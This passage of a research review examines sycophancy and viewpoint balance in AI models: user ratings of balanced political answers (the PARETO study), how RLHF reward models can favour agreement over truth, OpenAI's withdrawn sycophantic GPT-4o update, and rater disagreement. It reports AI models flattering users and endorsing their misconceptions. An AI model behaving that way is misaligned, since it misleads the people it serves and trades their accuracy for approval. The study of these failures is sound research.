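| Yu and Rau | Critical; neutral; mildly affirming | A stranger's | None; tone changed with level | Rated a series of replies |

Tone alone can affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes work by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so their participants may have disliked the accuracy-first assistant's manner of disagreeing rather than the disagreement itself.

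The most direct evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiment with written replies. Supportive and critical replies were each written in a machine-like style and in the style of a close friend. In the machine-like style, the supportive reply raised participants' intention to return by 0.83 points over the critical one. If that style is the baseline in the regression, as the reported averages suggest, the advantage shrank to about 0.26 points in the friendly style. The advantage in moral trust shrank from 0.61 points to about zero. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that telling people they are wrong loses much less approval in a friendly style than in a machine-like one. Style did not affect whether participants thought they were in the right, so warmth might make criticism more acceptable without making it more persuasive.

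The shared tone instructions in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies make tone a less likely explanation for their results but don't rule it out. An assistant can sympathise with a user about a painful quarrel without deciding who was right, but the second pass that removed validating language from the neutral assistant's answers may have removed some sympathy along with the agreement. Testing this would require a neutral assistant that acknowledged the user's feelings as fully as the sycophantic one did.

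Most of the experiments also concern personal problems, where people often want comfort as well as advice and there may be no fact to check. Such use is common; in a Korean survey cited by Lee, 44.1 percent of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. But people might want agreement less when they ask about a tax form or a proof. Political questions seem more like personal ones. Besides Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research showing that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. How people react to balanced political answers is a separate question, because such answers need not disagree with anyone.

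Most of these results are ratings from people who saw only one assistant. A higher average rating shows that one group was more satisfied than another, but not how many people would choose the assistant that agrees with them if they could try both. Only the choice study measured that directly, but its participants chose after three turns with each assistant, and they reported what they would want to do next. None of these experiments tracked which assistant people went back to on their own.

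Preference training relies on choices between answers, so the choice study resembles it more closely than the ratings do. But its participants judged conversations about their own lives, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to strangers' prompts. Yu and Rau's results suggest that people with no stake in a conflict may trust heavy flattery less. The people who read strangers' posts for Cheng and colleagues still rated supportive replies higher, but they were told to imagine themselves as the writer, and the only alternative was a reply saying the writer was wrong. A direct test would ask the people who wrote the prompts and outside raters to choose between the same pairs of answers, then compare how often each group chose the agreeable one.

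## Whether users mind being shown several viewpoints

An assistant can give a balanced answer to a political question by presenting opposing sides without endorsing one. If people approved of balanced answers much less than of answers that took their own side, training on their approval would work against Overton pluralism on the questions that divide them most. In a large American study published in May 2026, the difference in approval was small on average but bigger on a few issues. However, participants rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between them.

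### A standard based on approval

The study tested maximum equal approval, a standard for political answers that Stray (2025) proposed in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. People on each side of a dispute judge whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. The best answer wins as much approval as possible while winning the same amount from each side. The idea resembles Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles that the parties to a dispute accept as accurate accounts of their views. Stray rejected the simpler standard that a neutral assistant never changes anyone's mind, because an assistant trained that way would have to withhold good arguments whenever they might persuade someone.

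Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the standard a mathematical form. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval of an answer among people on each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

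y* = argmin over y in P of |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The frontier matters because two sides can dislike an answer equally. If a refusal to answer scored 0.40 with both sides, the gap between their scores would be zero. But an answer that scored 0.68 with one side and 0.69 with the other would please both more, so the refusal would not be on the frontier.

A balanced answer may satisfy both maximum equal approval and Overton pluralism, but the two can conflict. Stray and colleagues point out that adding another view to an answer always improves its coverage but can lower approval, because some readers object to the view or find the answer too long. Maximum equal approval also doesn't require sample diversity, since an assistant could meet it by giving everyone the same text.

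### The cost of balance

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage, and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose issues that depend mainly on values rather than facts. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to strongly for or against the policy. One was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

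Each question got eight answers of about 150 words at most, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer with a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

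The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The approval score runs from 0 to 1, with each step of the five-point agreement scale worth 0.25. The table gives the average scores from participants on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue, and the average an assistant would get if its users were evenly split.

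| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Evenly split users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.655 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 |
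| Argument for each user's own side | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.745 |

People rated arguments for their own side highest. Compared with those, each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower, about a quarter of a step, and arguments for the other side 0.27 lower, slightly more than a full step. The balanced answer achieved maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues, while none of the other seven types did so on more than 15 percent. Equal space did not guarantee this result, because one side might have trusted AI less or found its own paragraph unconvincing.

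The balanced answer had a smaller lead over the default answers, the best of which averaged 0.67. Liberals rated GPT-5.4's default answers (0.72) above its balanced ones (0.69), so the gain from balance came entirely from conservatives, whose approval rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found something similar in an earlier study of 10,007 Americans (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models*, 2025). When they prompted models to be neutral, users saw the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

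### When the assistant does not know who is asking

If users are evenly split and a developer has to give them all the same kind of answer, an argument for either side would average 0.61 approval and the balanced answer 0.685. A developer who cared only about approval would therefore choose the balanced answer.

A lopsided group of users could change this. If a share p of users were conservative, the conservative argument would do better than the balanced answer when

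0.74p + 0.48(1 − p) > 0.68p + 0.69(1 − p)

which simplifies to 0.06p > 0.21(1 − p). Each conservative gains 0.06 from the one-sided answer and each liberal loses 0.21, so conservatives would have to outnumber liberals by 3.5 to 1, or make up about 78 percent of users. The threshold for the liberal argument is the same.

A balanced answer loses its advantage once the assistant can tell which side each user is on. An assistant that gave each user an argument for their own side would average 0.745. Users who got the other side's argument would give it 0.475 on average, so guessing each user's side would score higher than a balanced answer if the guesses were right more than about 78 percent of the time. Some guesses would be easy, because the user's question about the minimum wage already suggests what they think. A balanced answer can therefore get higher average approval when users are anonymous,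 and a one-sided answer when responses are personalised, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

### Readers who object to the other side

On some issues, balance lowered approval much more. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative argument. On moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower than for the liberal argument. Both sides had the same space, so Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. A 26 percent drop from the average starting score of 0.74 would be 0.19 points. If balance still raised the other side's score by 0.21, a one-sided answer would score higher overall when just over half of users were on its side, instead of 78 percent.

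One participant objected to a balanced answer, saying there was "no place for school vouchers, period". Such strong reactions were rare. Averaged over all seven statements, 4 percent of balanced answers received very low ratings (0.25 or less), compared with 7 percent of default answers and 14 percent of one-sided ones.

The researchers used a language model to classify the comments of people who gave these very low ratings. Among those who had read a balanced answer, 10 percent complained of false balance, but 45 percent called it one-sided or unbalanced. This resembles the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Because of this effect, Stray had suggested that on a question such as whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, even the best answer might win only 20 percent approval from each side. PARETO has no question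 about a war, but on each of its 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

When people rated fairness instead of approval, they found an argument for their own side alone about as fair as an answer that gave both sides. The balanced answers scored lower by an average of 2 percent or less. Ratings of fairness and approval were also strongly correlated, so people may partly have been reporting how much they liked the answer in both cases. A developer who collected fairness ratings to reward balance might find that the ratings hardly distinguish balanced answers from ones the rater agrees with.

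### What people say they want

Few people ask for several viewpoints when they describe an ideal assistant in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short replies to a survey question about how an AI model should behave, from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent. Only 10 percent asked for several viewpoints or sources, or for respect for all cultures. Another 12 percent wanted customisation, and 18 percent objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence its users.

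People who asked for the truth meant different things. Some wanted the assistant to present "all sides" so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted claims backed by expert consensus, and an answer that gave equal space to a view experts reject could annoy them. Still others wanted to hear unpopular claims and complained of censorship or political correctness. At least one person openly asked for answers in line with their religious views.

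The 10 percent figure probably understates how many people would welcome a balanced answer. The replies averaged 40 words, and people may not mention things they want but take for granted. The coding was also uncertain, because two people who independently sorted a sample of replies agreed only moderately on which values each expressed.

What people say they want may also be a poor guide to what they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same project and found two in which the user picked the answer with the most factual errors. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a person who asks for truth can reward something else, perhaps without noticing.

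### A balanced chatbot for people who distrust the news

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) found that conspiracy believers trusted a balanced news chatbot more than other people did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The chatbot offered eight headlines about climate change, four in favour of climate action and four against it, and participants read summaries of at least four articles. Each summary gave one perspective, so the variety came from the choice of headlines.

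In the first study, 84 people with strong conspiracy beliefs rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.39 among 93 people with weak ones. The gap in their intention to use such a chatbot was wider, at 5.86 against 4.05. The two groups did not differ in whether they thought humans had caused global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have contradicted the conspiracy believers' views. Dubey and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 58 people selected for their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The results were similar, with trust at 5.54 among believers and 4.54 among the others.

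Dubey and colleagues suggest that conspiracy believers often feel the news leaves out their views, and may have valued a source that gave those views equal space. People with mainstream beliefs probably thought the articles added for balance were wrong. PARETO reports a similar pattern. Conservatives gained when GPT-5.4's default answers were replaced with balanced ones, and liberals lost slightly. How people feel about balance may depend on whether they are used to seeing their own view left out.

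Neither study shows that people prefer balance to agreement, because no participant used a chatbot that offered articles from only one side. The instructions also told participants that such chatbots present a balanced selection, which may have raised their trust. People can approve of a range of articles without paying much attention to all of them. In the first study, strong believers spent less time than weak believers on three of the four mainstream articles, and also on one of the four opposing articles. However, the weak believers appear to have been considerably older and may have read more slowly for that reason.

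Climate change also raises a problem that PARETO mostly avoids by using questions about values. In an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026), Dubey said that placing fringe views beside a scientific consensus risks a false equivalence, and that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation. Stray and colleagues expect readers to withhold approval from misleading arguments for the other side, which would push assistants towards accuracy. They have not tested this, and readers might be more forgiving of misleading arguments for their own side.

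### Ratings and choices

In PARETO, participants rated balanced answers only slightly lower on average than arguments for their own side, but this may not hold in preference training, where people choose between answers. Participants rated one answer on each issue and did not see the alternatives. The average gap of 0.06 could arise if 24 percent of people rated their own side's argument one step above the balanced answer and everyone else rated the two equally. It could also arise if 60 percent rated their own side's argument one step higher, 36 percent one step lower and 4 percent the same. Because nobody rated both answers on the same issue, these cases cannot be distinguished from the averages.

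The 78 percent threshold also applies only to ratings. A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. Suppose everyone chose their own side's argument over the balanced answer, and the balanced answer over the other side's argument. A one-sided answer would win most of its comparisons with the balanced one if more than half of users were on its side. If only 60 percent of the people on its side chose it, that side would have to make up more than 83 percent of users.

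The balanced answers in PARETO gave each side only one brief paragraph. But among people who liked the answer they read, 72 percent praised a balanced answer as clear and concise, compared with 82 percent for default answers and 87 percent for one-sided ones. An answer that covered four positions, or treated two in depth, would be longer and might lose more approval. Participants were also reading answers to other people's questions. The researchers sorted participants by side but not by strength of feeling, so the averages include people who had a position but cared little about it.

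Participants' stated willingness to use the AI again correlated strongly with their approval, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that a balanced assistant could succeed commercially. But people willing to use a balanced assistant might still prefer a partisan one, and the study did not let participants choose between them.

### Political and personal questions

These results are compatible with the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which most people chose a sycophantic assistant for a personal problem. People in PARETO also liked agreement best, by a small margin on average, and a small difference in ratings can produce a clear majority when people choose.

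Balanced answers also differ between the two settings. A balanced answer about the minimum wage includes the case for the user's own position. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant avoided validating its users, so they may have found little support in its answers. When someone describes a quarrel with a partner, the other perspective is often the partner's, and presenting it can imply that the user behaved badly, whereas an argument against a higher minimum wage does not accuse the reader of anything.

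People who ask about a personal problem may also want comfort, which people who ask about a carbon tax probably want less. Questions about abortion may be closer to the personal cases, because many people see their position as a moral conviction and may take an even-handed answer as a refusal to acknowledge a wrong.

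## How choices become a reward, and what is lost

Preference training uses people's choices, but not their reasons or how strongly they feel. The reward can therefore miss some of what people want. A reward model may score an answer higher simply because it agrees with the user. It also gives a single score to an answer that some raters like and others dislike. And raters can't choose a view that none of the candidate answers express, however many people hold it.

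### Agreement counted as quality

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people favoured answers that agreed with the user in real comparison data. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. Together the features predicted 71.3 percent of choices in data set aside for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset.

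In this dataset, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement helped only a little. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether a reward model would favor agreement over truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers had picked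 each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so the bare corrections were being compared with long, persuasive text. The 95 percent figure may reflect the missing explanation as much as a preference for agreement.

Crowdworkers who compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. Their mistakes therefore suggest they could not tell which answer was right, rather than that they wanted someone to agree with them.

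During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to what users said they liked and more often repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, some kinds of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so its earlier training probably contributed.

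More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and depends on the setting. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user. The model also graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, a distinction the earlier study did not make. The table shows how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and how often it agreed less. The last column gives the difference between these two shares when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

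| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (now Arena) | Visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

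When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Often this was reasonable, because the user was right. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of over 14 points for valid factual claims. But the advantage was about as large or larger for contested moral claims, at 14.7 points in HH-RLHF and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena. Contested claims matter most for the range of viewpoints, because an answer that simply agrees leaves out a position that reasonable people hold.

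The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the suspicion that people are easier to flatter when they judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and candidate answers, so this comparison is not conclusive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters generally reward flattery. They add that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could still learn to associate agreement with reward, and might then agree with invalid claims too.

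Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such an association would change a model's behaviour. When a user states a false belief, the model's possible answers either endorse it or correct it. If the endorsing answers have a higher average reward, light training makes the model endorse the belief more often. The shift is largest when the starting model is about as likely to endorse the belief as to correct it. A model that almost always corrects the belief has few endorsing answers for training to strengthen. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that such reward gaps were common.

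Model judges can also make a model more likely to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading rules, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. Training with rules that emphasised a value led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with rules that played it down. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random made the model more sycophantic in some cases and less in others. But the result shows that a developer could make a model more sycophantic without human ratings, by asking a judge to reward kindness.

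*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) also points out that rewarding agreement can shift the answers each user gets towards the view they already hold, even while the answers pooled across users stay varied.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

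OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits a finding in *CharacterFlywheel* that a predictor of thumbs-up ratings was biased towards sycophancy. However, OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the new signal, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

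OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

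The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are all forms of approval. If a model becomes more sycophantic and people like it more as a result, the change will look like an improvement in such a test. A developer would need a separate measure of sycophancy to notice the fault.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said in its first public statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The statement is quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum.

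OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems if necessary, even when user ratings looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up data, which it still described as often useful.

### When raters disagree

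A model free of sycophancy could still serve some users badly, because raters want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which raters had at most slight preferences.

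The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 percent of cases in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. In one example, raters had to choose between a 356-word list of considerations and a 53-word reply to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. Other disagreements concerned formatting, literary taste, technical difficulty, or a request that could mean two things. Mistakes in the answers contributed to only 14 percent of cases in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

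Most of these disagreements were about presentation, so they reveal little about how raters disagree about politics or religion. They do show that disagreement usually reflects more than carelessness, but standard reward learning treats it as random error around one correct preference.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short answer about the minimum wage and 40 percent prefer a long one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the short answer's reward will be higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer six times in ten, or if the 60 percent cared only slightly and the 40 percent cared a great deal. A developer who sees only the reward cannot tell these cases apart. In each case the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the short answer, which in the first case leaves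 40 percent of people with an answer they like less.

Developers often reduce several ratings to a majority vote before training, which makes the split look smaller. If five people drawn at random from this population vote on each comparison, the short answer wins 68 percent of the comparisons, and the difference in reward nearly doubles to 0.77. With a very large panel, the short answer would win almost every comparison, so a 60/40 split would look like unanimity.

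*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled judgements cannot distinguish full agreement among raters from an even split. This is too strong if the developer keeps every individual judgement, because unanimous choices then produce a much larger difference in reward between two answers than evenly divided ones do. But the reward still doesn't show whether an even split comes from two groups with firm opposing preferences or from raters who are mostly indifferent.

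In practice, though, reward models do seem overconfident about divisive pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings after combining the raters' judgements. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points when each answer had raters who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 points when most raters had called a tie. Reward models trained on every individual judgement also had trouble distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided raters.

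### How reward learning combines different groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model trained on a divided population ranks answers by their Borda count, rather than simply adopting the majority's favourite. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. Their result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people choose it over each of the alternatives.

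The imagined survey on income inequality can illustrate the rule if we add people's second, third and fourth choices:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Minimum wage | Job training | Basic income | Tax cuts |
| 20% | Job training | Basic income | Tax cuts | Minimum wage |
| 15% | Basic income | Job training | Tax cuts | Minimum wage |
| 10% | Tax cuts | Job training | Basic income | Minimum wage |

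The minimum wage wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the other policies, so its Borda count is 0.55. Job training loses narrowly to the minimum wage but beats basic income 85 percent of the time and tax cuts 90 percent of the time, which gives it 0.73. Basic income gets 0.50 and tax cuts 0.22. The reward model will therefore score job training highest, even though most people would choose the minimum wage over it.

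A compromise that almost everyone ranks first or second may well be a good recommendation. But the result depends on which candidate answers raters see. If the developer had shown them only the minimum wage and job training, the minimum wage would have scored higher.

Borda counts also ignore how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from wealthy families. These users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users are wealthy and information about the grant lowers each one's satisfaction by 0.1 points, while each poorer student gains 1 point. Including the information then raises average satisfaction by 0.12 points. But answers that include it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers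 without it higher.

Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem, because the information may be absent from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the correct ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also point out that ignoring strong feelings can be useful, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters may also have an incentive to lie, because under a Borda count a person can sometimes help their favourite answer by voting against its closest rival, even when they like the rival.

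The researchers also tested the effect of hidden context on real reward models, using HH-RLHF. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of this dataset and the less harmful one in the other. The test prompts were jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained on the harmlessness half. A model trained on both halves, with no record of which instruction the raters had followed, did so for 25.1 percent.

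### How much benefit can disappear

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much worse off people could be, on average, because training uses only their choices. A reward model learns the single set of tastes that best explains everyone's choices, and they call the imaginary person with those tastes a "mythical user". An assistant that pleases this user may not please real people.

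Their measure, distortion, is the average benefit of the best possible model divided by the average benefit of the trained one, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half the benefit they could have had. If each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

when there are many possible answers. Here k measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. At k = 2, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 88 percent of the time, and the limit is 1.3. At k = 5, they pick it 99.3 percent of the time, and the limit is 2.5.

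A numerical example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At k = 5, the first group almost always chooses A, but the second group chooses against it only 62 percent of the time because they hardly care. A therefore wins about half its comparisons, as every other answer does, so the data don't show that its average value is 0.20 and that of the others only 0.08. The loss can be greater when people choose more reliably, because those who strongly prefer an answer already choose it nearly every time and can't show the strength of their preference by choosing it much more often.

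RLHF can do considerably worse than this limit. If the model is free to move away from its starting point, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice the limit when k is large. If it has to stay close, as the KL penalty encourages, distortion can grow exponentially with k. The reward model fits the comparisons raters made most often, and it may misjudge two answers they rarely compared. If the starting model mostly gives those two answers, the error can determine what the model learns.

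Gölz and colleagues found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, but this does not guarantee variety. In the income example with full rankings, 55 percent of people prefer the minimum wage to each alternative, so without a constraint to stay near the starting model, Nash learning would recommend it every time.

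These are worst cases in theory, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured how satisfied different groups would be with the coffee the model served them. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that knew which groups each person belonged to. Coffee is very different from abortion or the minimum wage, but the example suggests that losses can be modest when tastes are not sharply opposed.

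When tastes are sharply opposed, a model that treats everyone the same gives less average benefit. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally large groups that prefer opposite answers, each valuing its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Whatever mixture of the two answers the model gives everyone, the average benefit is 0.5. If the model knows each person's group, it can give everyone their favourite and raise the average to 1. That would suit people who disagree about the length of an answer, but on politics it could mean that each person hears only the view they already favour.

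### Reward models in 2026

Hidden context would matter less if users stated what they wanted and reward models took account of it. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, and four versions of the prompt, each making a different answer the right one. When the task was to define armed robbery, one version asked for a precise legal definition, which called for a terse, formal answer. Another mentioned a safety workshop for teenagers, which called for a longer, more casual one.

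The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two answers 69.97 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best result for picking the right answer out of four was 49.27 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The model with that result, a large language model asked to rank the answers, gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a prompt only 16 percent of the time. The best model trained specifically as a reward model did so 58 percent of the time and was almost as accurate.

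Models wrote all of RMGAP's prompts and answers. The answers differ in style but not in viewpoint, so RMGAP tests only a limited form of steerable pluralism. Nobody checked whether a better score on it leads to a better assistant. Even so, the reward models often missed preferences that the prompt had made clear, so collecting more information about users may not be enough.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that the prompt did not state. They used 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted covered. A model wrote two answers to each question, one that met these wishes and one that deliberately avoided them. In the main test, the reward models were given only the question and the answers, and the best accuracy in any subject area was 75.94 percent. Some of that accuracy probably came from wishes that most people share. Human reviewers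 also rated the rejected answers slightly lower for helpfulness and accuracy, which may have made the test easier.

### Views missing from the candidate answers

Even a perfect reward model could not learn a preference that raters had no chance to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers raters only secular replies, the data will contain no evidence that anyone wanted a religious one.

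To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared people's choices with models' answers on two scales from the long-running, international World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational values, such as reason and social change. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy).

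The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers. For most prompts, the researchers prepared three of the answers, one for each end of one of the two scales and a balanced one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A person's score on each scale was the average position of the prepared answers they chose.

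In every country, most people's scores were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in their own words, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

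The models' English answers matched the preference scores of 41 percent of people, counted as those who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The other 59 percent had combinations of values that no model's average reflected.

This comparison probably overstates the difference somewhat. People chose from a menu that included answers at both extremes, while the models wrote their own answers. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone preferred Llama's default answer. Each person's scores rest on only about 14 relevant prompts, compared with about 42 for a model, so chance alone would spread people's scores more widely. These problems would not explain why 21 models from different developers all lean the same way in English.

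### Making the candidates differ

Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. Each run is independent, so a model that strongly favours one kind of answer will often produce only that kind. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that only 15 percent of sets of four answers included at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one.

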